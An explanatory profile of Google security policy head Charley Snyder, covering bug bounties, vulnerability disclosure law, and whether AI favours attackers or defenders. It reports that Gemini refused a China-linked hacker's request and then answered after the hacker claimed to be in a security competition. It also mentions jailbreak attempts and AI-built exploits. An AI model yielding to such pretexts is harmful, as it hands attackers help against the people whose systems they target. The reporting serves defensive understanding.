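# Charley Snyder of Google on AI and cybersecurity policy

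## Charley Snyder's career and public record

Charley Snyder is Head of Security Policy at Google and a former cyber official at the US Department of Defense. He works on cybersecurity policy, meaning the laws, public spending and company rules that determine who looks for flaws in software and who has to fix them. Artificial intelligence has made the field more urgent because a program that can find flaws in code is as useful to hackers trying to exploit them as to companies trying to fix them. Snyder argues that defenders can gain the advantage over attackers, most fully in a February 2024 essay. Most of his other public statements concern the older problem of how to find and fix flaws before someone exploits them.

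### What a head of security policy does

As Google's head of security policy, Charley Snyder works between engineers who know how attacks work and staff who talk to lawmakers. His speaker biography in the listing for *The Hackers, The Lawyers, And The Defense Fund*, a panel at the hacker convention DEF CON, describes the job as organising Google's expertise and technology to help with public policy problems of online safety.

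Google's job notice *Security Policy Manager, Government Affairs and Public Policy* (2025) advertised a post in Washington in the same line of work as Snyder's own. The person hired would "develop and execute public policy campaigns on issues of concern to Google". The department deals with legislators, regulators and executive-branch officials and shares "the company's perspective" with them. Google's *How AI Can Reverse the Defender’s Dilemma* includes using AI for cyberdefence among the company's security priorities.

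Snyder speaks for a company with money at stake. Venables and Snyder (2024) wrote in the newsletter *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that organisations using cloud services would "particularly benefit" from AI in security. Google sells cloud services, so although the claim may be right, it needs support from someone who doesn't sell them.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A hypothetical online shop uses two-factor authentication, which requires customers to enter a password and then a code from their phone. A researcher notices that if she enters her password and then types the address of the account page, she can get in without entering the code. She has found a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. To prove it, she writes an exploit, in this case a short program that logs in this way automatically. The flaw is a zero-day as long as the maker of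 the shop's software does not know about it or has had no time to fix it.

The researcher writes to the maker, explains the problem and names a date on which she will publish it, a process called vulnerability disclosure. The maker then writes a patch, a change to the software that makes the account page check for the code. Until the shop installs the patch, thieves can use the published description to exploit the flaw. If the maker runs a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for such reports, it pays her. Her work counts as good-faith security research because she looked for the flaw in order to get it fixed, with no intent to harm.

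The date matters a good deal in practice. Project Zero, a Google team that studies zero-days in many companies' products, sets deadlines for the makers it notifies. Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, reported that the team will shorten its disclosure deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. Attackers sometimes find a flaw before the maker does. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Google had observed a group planning a big operation around a previously unknown flaw that let them bypass two-factor authentication in a popular system administration tool.

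### From Congress to the Pentagon

Snyder worked on cybersecurity and counterterrorism as a professional staff member for the House Homeland Security Committee, then spent several years in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. His Lawfare author page, *Charley Snyder*, lists his last post there as Deputy Director of Strategic Cyber Defense and Capabilities. He wrote strategy and policy to counter foreign cyber threats and worked on modernising the department's information security practices and technology. The page also lists him as responsible for two programmes relevant to his later arguments, the Hack the Pentagon bug bounty and the department's vulnerability disclosure programme.

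### The first US government bug bounty

Microsoft, Google and Facebook had paid outsiders to report security flaws for several years before any federal agency tried it. An outsider who found a flaw in a Pentagon website had no official way to report it and sometimes faced legal hurdles. The Defense Digital Service, a team of technologists whom Defense Secretary Ash Carter had recruited for short tours of duty, got approval for a trial in January 2016.

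The official account is *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*, by the US Digital Service, the government technology unit to which the team belonged. The Defense Department hired HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other organizations. Hackers registered with HackerOne, which brought in a private firm to check their backgrounds. This arrangement also eased a fear among hackers that the Pentagon wanted their names for a database. Department lawyers worked through the rules on payments, including whether a government employee could collect one.

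From 18 April to 12 May, participants could attack five public websites, including defense.gov. The department excluded its critical networks, according to DoD News' *Defense Secretary Ash Carter Releases Hack the Pentagon Results* (2016). HackerOne sorted the reports and allocated the payments, while a Pentagon team stood by to fix confirmed flaws almost as soon as they arrived. The organisers held daily calls with the offices concerned and had agreed beforehand what to do if someone went outside the permitted sites.

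The first report arrived 13 minutes after the start, and 200 had come in within six hours, according to The Watch, a military journal. More than 1,400 people registered, and over 250 of them submitted at least one report. The Daily Star's *'Hack the Pentagon' reveals 138 flaws* puts the total at 1,189 reports. The department accepted 138 as genuine, unique and eligible for a bounty, and fixed all of them.

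The contract cost $150,000. About half went to the hackers as rewards, or roughly $540 per accepted flaw. With HackerOne's services included, the total was just under $1,100 per flaw. The department estimated that a comparable audit by an outside firm would have cost more than $1 million.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. Nobody ran the million-dollar audit on the same five sites, and the estimate came from the department whose programme it made look good. The $150,000 also leaves out the pay of the staff who stood by to make repairs. The USDS account contains better evidence for bounties. In under four weeks, a crowd of outsiders found 138 flaws that the department's earlier penetration tests, in which testers attack a system to look for holes, had missed.

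Someone also had to read all those reports. Between eight and nine came in for each one accepted, so an agency that opened a bounty without people to sort them would soon have a backlog. The Pentagon seems to have recognized this. When it asked for bids on further bounties that August, it required vendors to sort and rank reports within 48 hours, according to FCW (2016), a magazine on federal technology.

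In a June 2016 article on the website of the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, Carter wrote that outside hackers had also freed the department's own specialists to spend more time fixing flaws than finding them. This works only if the owner can fix flaws quickly. The Pentagon controlled the five websites, so a repair on the server protected every visitor at once. A flaw in software on millions of phones is harder to fix because the patch has to reach each phone.

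The targets were also easy ones. When Carter announced a second contest, Hack the Army, he contrasted the Army's more dynamic recruiting sites with "simply static websites that aren't operationally significant" (U.S. Department of Defense, *Building on the Lessons Learned from Hacking the Pentagon*). FCW had the impression that officials saw bounties as an efficient way to catch common mistakes that should never have been in the code. But a Pentagon cyber policy director cited by The Watch said more than a dozen of the flaws were high-risk. Still, Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security, said in an interview with The Record (*Katie Moussouris*) that bounties uncover only a fraction of vulnerabilities. The 2016 trial fits that view. It is good evidence that paying outsiders turns up ordinary mistakes on public websites at low cost, but it provides very little evidence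 about the well-hidden flaws that a foreign intelligence service would look for in a military network.

It is hard to tell how much of the pilot was Snyder's work. DoD News credited the Defense Digital Service with the idea and with carrying it out, and the USDS account doesn't mention him. Lawfare's page says he was "responsible for" the pilot, while the DEF CON biography says more modestly that he "helped create and manage" it. The DEF CON description is probably safer, with the technologists supplying the idea and Snyder helping to make it work inside the department.

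Snyder's role in the follow-up is clearer. On 18 November 2016 Snyder, then a senior adviser on cyber policy, and Lisa Wiswell of the Defense Digital Service briefed reporters on a new vulnerability disclosure policy, which Carter signed three days later. The policy offered no payment, but it set out how anyone could legally test for and report flaws in any Defense Department website, and it committed the department to deal in good faith with people who did so. The department consulted the Justice Department's criminal division while drafting it.

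The policy was broader than the bounty, which had covered five sites for a few weeks and admitted only registered participants. It was also simpler to run. An agency that can't afford a contest can still publish a reporting address and a promise not to prosecute, and the USDS account recommended giving researchers such a channel even where no bounty was running. At Google, Snyder again took up the cause of legal protection for good-faith researchers.

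### After the Pentagon

Snyder left the department around the turn of 2017 and became an affiliate of the Belfer Center's Cyber Security Project. During that period, he and Michael Sulmeyer, another former Pentagon official, wrote a long article for Lawfare on how the defence authorisation act for 2017 would affect military cyber operations. The article has nothing to do with AI, but it is useful because it shows how Snyder reads a law and predates his work for Google.

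The most prominent change was the promotion of US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks, to a full combatant command. The two men called the promotion largely symbolic, since it would let the command do little that it could not already do. They cared more about less visible clauses that gave Cyber Command a say over budgets, training and requirements, powers mostly held by the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines. They warned that the command lacked the staff and resources to use these powers. The civilian office that was to oversee it had no permanent positions and relied on staff borrowed briefly from elsewhere.

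They were skeptical of some other measures. They saw new hiring rules for cyber specialists as "marginal reforms" and doubted that emergency purchasing powers would help much once an attack was imminent, when it might be too late to order more firewalls. Throughout, they asked whether an office had the people and money to do what Congress had told it to do, a test that can fairly be applied to Snyder's own later proposals.

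He then became global head of vulnerability management at Goldman Sachs, responsible for tracking flaws across the company's systems and getting them fixed. According to his DEF CON biography, which identifies the employer only as a large financial institution, he was also in charge of bug bounties and dealing with outside researchers there. By April 2023 he was Google's head of security policy, having already handled outsiders' reports of flaws for a government and a bank.

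### Public statements by date

The list runs from his last weeks at the Pentagon to his most recent known essay.

- 18 November 2016: press briefing, with Lisa Wiswell, on the Defense Department's vulnerability disclosure policy.
- Early 2017: signed article, with Michael Sulmeyer, in Lawfare, on the law for military cyber operations.
- 13 April 2023: signed article on Google's blog, by Snyder (2023), in *New initiatives to reduce the risk of vulnerabilities and protect researchers*.
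- 20 April 2023: press remark in Dark Reading's *New Policy Group Wants to Improve Cybersecurity Disclosure, Support Researchers* (2023), on a lobbying group that Google co-founded.
- After the April 2023 launch of a legal defence fund for researchers: talk, as a member of the DEF CON panel about that fund.
- October 2023: press remarks.
- 28 February 2024: signed article, the essay on AI and cyber defence in the newsletter of Venables and Snyder; Phil Venables, then Google Cloud's security chief, wrote only the introduction.

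The known public record is mostly from 2023 and 2024. There is no known article, press remark or talk by Snyder from 2025 or 2026, nor any known session at the RSA Conference, the security industry's big annual meeting.

Other people have since spoken for Google in Washington. In December 2025, Royal Hansen, its vice president for privacy, safety and security engineering, testified before two subcommittees of the House Homeland Security Committee, Snyder's former employer (*Testimony of Royal Hansen*, 2025). Six months later, Sandra Joyce, the head of Google's threat intelligence group, testified before one of the same subcommittees at a hearing on AI and critical infrastructure (*Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, 2026). That June, Kate Charlet, Google's senior director for privacy, safety and security policy, spoke for the company on the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy's panel *AI Cybersecurity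 After the Executive Order* (2026). These are not Snyder's own statements, though he may well agree with them and may have helped prepare them.

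## Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Snyder's case for AI starts from the defender's dilemma, an old complaint among security staff that a defender must stop every attack while an attacker needs to succeed only once. A hacker who wants a company's customer records can try one employee after another, then one server after another, so the company has to protect all of them all the time.

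### The arithmetic of the dilemma

As a hypothetical example, suppose an attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts on a company, each with a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that all of them fail is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If better defences cut the chance per attempt tenfold, to 0.01%, the chance of at least one success falls to about 10%. If the attacker then uses AI to make ten times as many attempts, it rises back to about 63%.

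If an attacker makes n independent attempts, each with probability p of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this depends almost entirely on n times p. To keep the risk from rising, defenders therefore have to cut p at least as fast as attackers raise n. AI could plausibly help defenders do the first or attackers do the second.

Real attempts are not independent, which sometimes helps the defender. If one filter recognises the trick used in a thousand emails, all of them fail. An intruder who breaks in also usually has more steps to take, and must avoid being noticed at every one. If it takes five more steps to reach the customer records, and the company has a 20% chance of noticing each one, the intruder gets there unnoticed only about a third of the time.

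Google discussed the dilemma in a 2024 white paper, *Secure, Empower, Advance*, which Snyder presented in a February 2024 essay. The company called the usual slogans about the dilemma over-simplified but accepted the basic complaint. It blamed software that grows more complicated every year and internet protocols that engineers designed to move data reliably, with little thought for checking who was sending it. It also pointed out that most organisations worth attacking have no IT staff.

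### More data on the defenders' side

In the essay, Snyder gave three reasons for thinking that AI would help defenders more than attackers. He wrote "we believe", speaking for Google, and he thought that securing the advantage would require research and policy.

His first reason was that defenders have more data. Security companies and large organisations keep records of logins, running programs and network connections, and for years they had more of these than they could use. Venables and Snyder described how defenders could train models to recognise attacks, using these records and the threat reports that companies have become better at sharing. Google's white paper added that one security company can learn almost at once from hundreds or thousands of customers. A few sophisticated attackers have large private collections of data, but none matches what defenders hold collectively.

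VirusTotal, Google's service for checking suspicious files, was up to 70% better at detecting malicious scripts with AI than with traditional methods alone. In Gmail, a very small text model improved spam detection by 38% and reduced false alarms by more than 19%. These are Google's figures for products it sells, but they fit the argument, since both tasks depend on many earlier examples.

Snyder called the data advantage "fragile". According to the white paper, this is because some attackers will have better models than a particular defender, and because attackers can steal or tamper with models. The advantage also depends on defenders sharing what they know, and Google conceded that the industry had launched and relaunched sharing schemes for two decades.

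Attackers can steal AI models just as they steal other files. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a healthcare case in which attackers stole a proprietary AI model along with drug research and demanded a ransom. The case isn't evidence that anyone has stolen a defender's detection model.

### Safer code

Snyder's second reason was that he expected AI tools to steer engineers towards code and settings that are secure by design, meaning that whole classes of vulnerability cannot arise in them. He also expected the tools to verify formal properties of a system, which means proving mathematically that a program always obeys a stated rule, such as never reading memory outside the area reserved for it. Google hoped AI would help rewrite old components in programming languages that rule out such memory errors.

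This reason is the most fundamental of the three, because it would remove flaws before an attacker could look for them. In the arithmetic above, some values of p would fall to zero, and in those cases more attempts would no longer help the attacker.

But a proof covers only the rule that someone wrote down. A tool could prove that the online shop's account page never misuses memory, and the page would still fail to check for the second login code, because nobody had stated that every route to it must require the code. Somebody also has to apply the tools to old software, including software whose maker has lost interest in it. And Google acknowledged that AI will help developers produce more software, which adds to the complexity it blamed for the trouble, so the total number of flaws could grow even if each program has fewer.

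### Less routine work and more trained staff

Snyder's third reason was that generative AI can do tedious tasks for defenders and help them learn through ordinary language. An analyst can ask for every unusual login from the past week without learning a query language, and can get a summary of the alerts. Google reported a 51% time saving for its own incident analysts, with better written results.

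Snyder thought AI could help even organisations with no defenders. Google argued in the white paper that giving each small organisation a capable AI assistant should improve defence more than the same technology improves attack, because every attacker already has some skill, while tens of thousands of these organisations have little or none. It cited early studies in which inexperienced workers gained the most from AI.

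The weakness of this argument is that it covers only existing attackers. AI can also help people who wanted to break into computers but lacked the skill, and these beginners have a lot to gain too. Google itself expected AI to help attackers "with limited resources and capabilities". By September 2026, a headline by Townsend (2026) described this as already happening: *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*.

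Small organisations also have to act on the help they get. An accounting firm with no IT staff may get a clear warning that its file server needs a patch and still have nobody willing to restart the server on a working day. The firm would benefit more from software that installs the patch itself than from a good explanation of the problem.

### The claim about cloud users

Snyder claimed that cloud users gain most because building good models takes a great deal of data and computing power, and cloud providers have both. These providers, including Google, rent out computing to customers who would otherwise run their own machines, so the claim suits Google's business. Snyder thought similar gains were possible on a company's own machines but "very unlikely".

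A cloud provider can patch its infrastructure for thousands of customers at once, including those who would never have done so themselves. But the provider does not patch everything. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*, covering the second half of 2025, described attackers getting in through unpatched applications that customers ran themselves and firewall rules that customers had set too loosely. Compromised identities, such as stolen logins, played a part in 83% of compromises.

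These figures suggest that moving to the cloud still leaves customers with much of the security work where attackers exploit lapses. They don't refute Snyder, because they don't compare cloud customers with companies that run their own servers.

### What hackers asked Gemini to do

On 4 October 2023, four months before the essay, Snyder told a summit on election campaign security at Google's Virginia offices that attackers were "absolutely experimenting" with AI to produce propaganda and other fake content, according to The Washington Times (2023). He said his team had also seen them use it to improve their language to trick victims, and he expected much more experimentation.

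Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hacking groups, has since published a series of reports on how attackers use AI, including Google's Gemini model. Snyder has no known role in the reports.

The first, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, came out in January 2025. It drew on research from 2024 and covered state-backed hackers from more than 20 countries, according to TechTarget. Iranian and Chinese groups used Gemini most. Lazzaro (2025), in *Google’s Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn’t unlocked new attacks*, counted over 20 Chinese groups and 10 Iranian ones. They used Gemini to look up targets, fix faulty code, write deceptive emails and translate material. North Korean groups used it to research nuclear power plants in South Korea.

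Some users tried to bypass Gemini's restrictions with instructions copied from the internet. Google said its safeguards limited what Gemini gave them, and that attempts to use Gemini against Google's own products failed. GTIG saw no group use AI to discover a new vulnerability. The hackers worked faster and in greater volume, which in the terms of the dilemma means more attempts (a larger n) with much the same chance of success for each (p).

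Ten months later, the November 2025 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described malicious programs that called on a language model while they were running. Russian state-backed hackers had used one against Ukraine. Another, which relied on Gemini, was still experimental and could not yet break into anything. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it.

The same edition shows that the blocking was uneven. Gemini refused to help a hacker linked to China find weaknesses in a computer the hacker had already broken into, but gave useful answers after the hacker claimed to be taking part in a security competition. An Iranian group that posed as students pasted in a program containing the address of its own control server, which helped Google disrupt the operation.

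The February 2026 edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* covered the last quarter of 2025 and named groups from North Korea, Iran, China and Russia. A North Korean group that impersonates recruiters used Gemini to research defence companies, including job roles and salaries. Iranian hackers gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona likely to get a reply. One Chinese group used it several days a week for coding and research, though Gemini refused its requests for forbidden capabilities. Google disabled accounts and used what it learned to strengthen the model's refusals. It still saw no "breakthrough capabilities" among state-backed hackers or propagandists.

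Snyder's 2023 warning about propaganda has partly held up. Propagandists kept experimenting with AI, but with modest results. In May 2026 GTIG suspected a pro-Russian campaign of cloning real journalists' voices, but it had not found the material that propagandists made with Gemini in circulation. Attackers made more progress in using AI to look for software flaws, which Snyder had not mentioned in his reported remarks.

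### The criminal zero-day of May 2026

The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a planned mass attack on an administration tool, the first case in which GTIG believed an attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. GTIG said that criminals had worked together to plan the attack. Their exploit bypassed the second login step but still required a valid username and password.

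GTIG had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. It did not believe that the model was Gemini. Its published evidence was mostly the style of the code, which had a textbook layout, many explanatory notes and a made-up severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the exploit but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the exploit. GTIG may have had other evidence that it did not publish.

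It is also unclear how close the criminals came to using the exploit. Google thought its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) noted that the criminals' mistakes had probably also hindered them. The tool's maker has issued a patch.

In the same edition, GTIG described Chinese and North Korean groups using AI to look for flaws on a larger scale. One North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. So the criminal case is not the only evidence of the change since January 2025.

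### What Google can and cannot see

Google can see what people type into Gemini, which accounts they use and what the model answers. When Google recognises an attacker, it can close the account, and sometimes it learns about the rest of an operation from what the attacker has pasted in.

GTIG can draw on Gemini's records, but it has no such view of other companies' models or of models that attackers download and run privately. The Russian program used against Ukraine relied on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through an outside service. GTIG learned this by studying the program itself. The team also learns from Google's incident responders, who investigate break-ins at other organisations, but its knowledge is still patchy.

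Even within Gemini, a spy's question can look exactly like a student's, so the counts of groups are minimums. A rise from one report to the next may partly reflect better detection, and a fall could mean that attackers had moved to a model with fewer restrictions. In September 2026, John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, went well beyond the counts with the remark that became the title of ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* (2026). He was careful to call this an assumption, though he is probably right.

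Google also has a commercial interest in this question. *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), its post on GTIG's November 2026 findings, promotes a security product built on Gemini. The company profits when readers believe that AI has made attacks worse and that AI is the remedy. The individual cases deserve more trust than the headlines, particularly where Google admits that an attack failed or that its own model helped attackers.

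### When a model can find flaws by reading code

The May case also complicates Snyder's first reason. Older tools for finding flaws either feed a program odd inputs until it crashes or search the code for known dangerous patterns. Both would probably have missed the flaw in the administration tool, because the code ran as its developer had written it. The mistake was an exception to the login rule that the developer should not have allowed. According to GTIG, the best language models are good at noticing such contradictions, although they still struggle with the complicated permission systems of large companies.

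To find a flaw this way, an attacker needs a capable general model and the software's code, which anyone can download if the software is open source. A decade of other companies' login records would help very little. The data advantage Snyder described in 2024 therefore helps much less with finding flaws than with detecting break-ins.

The criminals' exploit required a valid password, so a company with good records might have noticed someone logging in from an unusual place at an unusual hour, even without knowing about the flaw.

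Snyder's first reason relies on defenders sharing data, but attackers can use that data too once it is public. GTIG saw some attackers trying out a public collection of more than 85,000 vulnerability cases to make a model better at spotting flaws. WooYun, a Chinese bug bounty platform, had gathered the cases between 2010 and 2016.

Another advantage for defenders is that they can look for flaws first. A software maker can run a model over its code before release, with access to the design documents and to engineers who remember why they wrote it that way. Google's white paper predicted that AI-powered discovery would help defenders more than attackers, and quoted the security writer Bruce Schneier in support. Schneier had called reading code line by line a "tedious problem" of the kind that machine learning handles well, provided that someone could teach it to recognise a vulnerability. GTIG's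 account of the May flaw suggests that this condition is now at least partly met. But the quoted remark doesn't address who will gain from this ability, or when.

AI probably helps defenders more in the long term and attackers more in the short term. Makers of new software can search it for flaws before they release it, and if they do, attackers with the same models should find less and less. For software already running in offices and power stations, both sides can start searching on the same day. An attacker then needs only one usable flaw, while the maker has to repair all the serious ones and get the patches to every customer.

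A patch gives attackers information about the flaw it fixes. Mancini (2026), in the Hill article *Google*, reported GTIG's finding that attackers now use AI systems to continuously examine software updates, identify the flaw each one repairs and build an attack on it without human help. These attacks target customers who have not yet installed the update.

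## Finding and fixing software flaws

Defenders gain from AI only if someone repairs the flaws it finds, and Snyder wrote about repair before he wrote about AI. In his April 2023 post on Google's blog, which does not mention AI, he described the security industry as stuck in a cycle in which someone finds a flaw, the maker patches it and another appears. The post introduced *Escaping the Doom Loop*, an unsigned white paper in which Google made the same case at greater length.

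### Why flaws come back after a patch

Project Zero analysed 40 zero-days that attackers used in 2022 and found that 17 were variants of known flaws. Snyder put the share at over a third and blamed makers for fixing the original flaws incompletely.

The maker of the hypothetical online shop, for example, could add the missing check for the login code to the account page but leave the same hole in the page that lists past orders. A thief who studied the patch would then try the other pages. A better repair would put the check in one place that every page has to use. Google thought makers skipped such repairs because they either had not understood the underlying mistake or had other priorities.

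The count covers only detected attacks, and the other 23 zero-days would presumably have happened even if every earlier repair had been perfect. Google said the average user faces far more risk from known flaws that remain unpatched than from zero-days, though it gave no figure. Google's fix for an Android flaw, for example, may have to wait for the phone's manufacturer to adapt and test it, and then for an owner who puts off the update for weeks.

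### Snyder's four remedies

Snyder called for more openness, more attention to delays, repairs that deal with root causes and legal protection for researchers.

Google wanted software makers to be open about when attackers are exploiting their products and how many customers have installed each patch. It also wanted figures on how much testing a patch needs and how often patches fail. It asked governments, which keep some flaws secret for their own hacking, to publish how many they withhold and how many they report to the maker.

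Google also pledged to disclose publicly whenever it has evidence that someone has exploited a flaw in its products. SC Media's *Industry launches hacking policy council, legal defense fund to support security research* reports that the company already did this within seven days of discovery, so the pledge made an existing practice official policy. Outsiders would find it hard to tell if Google broke the pledge, since Google often holds the only evidence.

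Google was less critical of customers who delay patching than much of the security industry is. It thought people were too quick to scold organisations for not patching and overlooked how difficult patching can be. It wanted software makers to consider offering security fixes separately from new features, so that a hospital could install a fix without also installing a redesigned program. It also thought products should come with an expiry date, so that buyers know when patches will stop.

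Google found official guidance weak on root causes. A developer can follow every secure-development guideline from NIST, the US standards agency, without considering a programming language that rules out memory errors. The same idea became the secure-by-design part of Snyder's 2024 essay. Melissa Hathaway has since made a similar argument in an article whose abstract appears in Schneier (2026), *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*. She blames the flaws that AI models are now finding on an industry that put fast release ahead of secure design.

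The last remedy was to protect researchers who face legal threats for reporting flaws in good faith. Google wanted laws everywhere to consider a researcher's intent, as the US Justice Department already did when deciding whom to charge. It also opposed barring people with criminal records from reporting flaws, because the information is useful whoever sends it.

### The Hacking Policy Council and the legal defence fund

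Google backed this remedy by helping to found the Hacking Policy Council, a lobbying group, and by giving the first money to the Security Research Legal Defense Fund. Harley Geiger, a lawyer at the firm Venable, coordinated both. The council's early members included Intel and three companies that run bug bounties. When SC Media asked how the council had chosen them, Snyder called it "very much a coalition of the willing" and said there had been no real criteria. Bug bounty companies share the researchers' interest here because they earn more when outsiders can report flaws without fear.

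The fund pays for lawyers but does not represent anyone itself. Ellis (2026) wrote in *Joining the Security Research Legal Defense Fund Board* that applicants must show financial need and must have done their research in order to disclose flaws safely, and that the board votes on each grant. At the launch, Axios noted in *Legal and lobbying aid arrives for cybersecurity researchers* (2023) that the fund also has to investigate cases carefully so that malicious hackers do not trick it into paying for their defence.

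Snyder joined Geiger and two other lawyers on the DEF CON panel about the fund. The fifth speaker was Miles McCain, a Stanford student. He and his friends had reported a flaw in their classmates' startup and received a legal threat for it.

In 2022, three University of Malta students and a lecturer found flaws in a scheduling app for students and told its developers. Police later arrested the students. The fund gave $20,000 towards their defence, according to Malta Daily's *Washington’s SRLDF Awards $20,000 To Maltese Student Hackers*. A grant like this can pay for a good lawyer, but it doesn't change the law that allowed the arrests.

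The council's job is to change laws. On its page *Advocacy and Activism*, Disclose.io, a group that campaigns for legal protection of researchers, credits the council with more than 35 comments, statements and guides. Snyder sits on the council's advisory committee but may not share its positions in every detail. In May 2023 the council asked the US Treasury to confirm that companies may accept reports of flaws from people in sanctioned countries. That August it took up the problem that state prosecutors can bring cases that federal prosecutors would decline.

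The council turned to AI in December 2023, when it recommended legal protection for red teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. It also supported exempting AI research from the US copyright rule against breaking digital locks. The Copyright Office later clarified that several common techniques do not violate that rule, including jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions) and prompt injection (slipping a model instructions that override its own). The council probably had some influence on this clarification, though others may have asked for the same thing.

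Researchers who use AI as a tool have less protection. Disclose.io (2026), in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, found that none of the ten US state bills it examined protects security research done with AI's help. The bills regulate AI developers, so the danger to researchers is indirect. A Michigan bill would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model", and a cautious developer could respond by blocking legitimate tests too. Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, described a voluntary alternative for people who test AI systems, but it can protect them only from companies that adopt it.

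### Reporting flaws to governments

Snyder said the council was also founded because governments had begun to require companies to report vulnerabilities to them privately, and he thought it important to "get these laws right".

The European Union now has such a law, the Cyber Resilience Act. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also send a final report within 14 days of a patch or other remedy. The report goes to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national response team, which forwards it to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale, according to ENISA's factsheet *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). Markovic (2026) reports in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform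 for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the reporting platform was running by mid-September.

This gives officials more time to act. A national team that hears of attacks on a router can tell hospitals to disconnect it before a patch exists. Officials also learn of attacks that a maker would rather keep quiet. Such secrecy was one of Google's own complaints in 2023.

More than 50 security experts asked the EU to drop or change the rule while it was still a draft. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023) reproduces their letter. Google's Vint Cerf signed it, but Snyder did not. The signatories feared that dozens of agencies would share a live list of unpatched flaws, which spies could use and criminals could steal. They wanted a ban on using the reports for surveillance or attack, and they wanted the 72-hour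 reporting period to start only once a patch was public.

The signatories added that a skilled person can reconstruct a flaw just from knowing that it exists. This is hard to reconcile with Google's own practice. In July 2025, Project Zero announced that it would tell the public which company and product a flaw affected about a week after reporting it (Willis, 2025). If knowing that a flaw exists were so dangerous, Project Zero would be endangering users too. The signatories' argument was stronger on technical details, which Project Zero withholds at that stage, and on the lack of limits on what agencies may do with a report.

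Leaks are a realistic worry. Microsoft used to give security companies around the world early notice of flaws in its software. In July 2025 it cut back this access for companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, which would include China, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). Microsoft had been investigating whether a leak led to a series of hacks of its SharePoint software. But Microsoft sent those notices itself, so the risk exists with any list that many organisations can read, whoever runs it.

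The EU made some concessions to the critics but kept the 24-hour deadline. The act covers only exploitation by a malicious actor, which leaves out good-faith tests. The national team that first receives a report can also delay passing it on in exceptional circumstances, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. Since attackers already know about every flaw on the list, early warning is probably worth the risk where users can protect themselves, for instance by switching off a feature. The signatories had the better case for flaws that users can do nothing about until the patch arrives.

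### Big Sleep and CodeMender

Since Snyder's post, AI has changed how quickly flaws are found. Google DeepMind and Project Zero built Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for flaws. In 2024 it found a memory error in SQLite, a small database program that runs inside most phones and browsers, and the developers fixed it before the faulty code reached an official release. In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw (CVE-2025-6965), which attackers already knew about and were preparing to use. The next month Google announced 20 more, mostly in open-source software.

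By November 2026, Project Zero was finding several vulnerabilities a week in software where it had once found a few a year, according to Silvanovich (2026) in *Policy and Disclosure*.

CodeMender, also from Google DeepMind, writes fixes for software flaws. In October 2025 the company said that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months, and that researchers had reviewed each one before submitting it. *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, March 2026) praised both tools for finding and fixing deep flaws in systems as complex as the Chrome browser, but gave no newer count. Snyder is not known to have commented on either tool.

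### More reports than repairs

Suppose the volunteers who maintain an open-source program receive valid reports of 40 flaws a month and can fix 10. Their backlog grows by 30 a month and reaches 360 after a year. If they fix flaws in the order reported, a flaw reported at the end of the first month waits three months for repair, and one reported at the end of the year waits three years. To clear the backlog during the second year, they would have to fix 70 flaws a month.

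False reports make this worse. Almeida (2026) described maintainers, many of them unpaid, who received AI-generated reports of varying quality faster than they could check them. If the volunteers in the example also received 60 false reports a month and needed an hour to reject each one, they would have 60 fewer hours a month for repairs.

The US government also has a backlog. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds analysis to the public catalogue of flaws. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in April 2026 NIST gave up its goal of analysing every one, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026). By May it had marked 29,000 waiting flaws "Not Scheduled", according to Disclose.io's newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). Much of the rise came before AI was good at finding flaws, so AI has worsened an existing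 shortage. NIST later asked for advice on updating the database for AI, CyberScoop reported, and the Hacking Policy Council's *What We Do* page lists a reply dated 13 October.

In March 2026 Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI together pledged $12.5 million for open-source security. Kotsovinos and Flynn said the money would help maintainers move beyond finding flaws to getting fixes into use. If an experienced engineer costs $200,000 a year, the pledge would pay for about 60 engineers for a year. That could rescue some important projects, but there are millions of open-source programs. Most of these companies also build the models producing the reports, so it seems fair for them to pay for some of the repairs.

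### Project Zero's shorter deadlines

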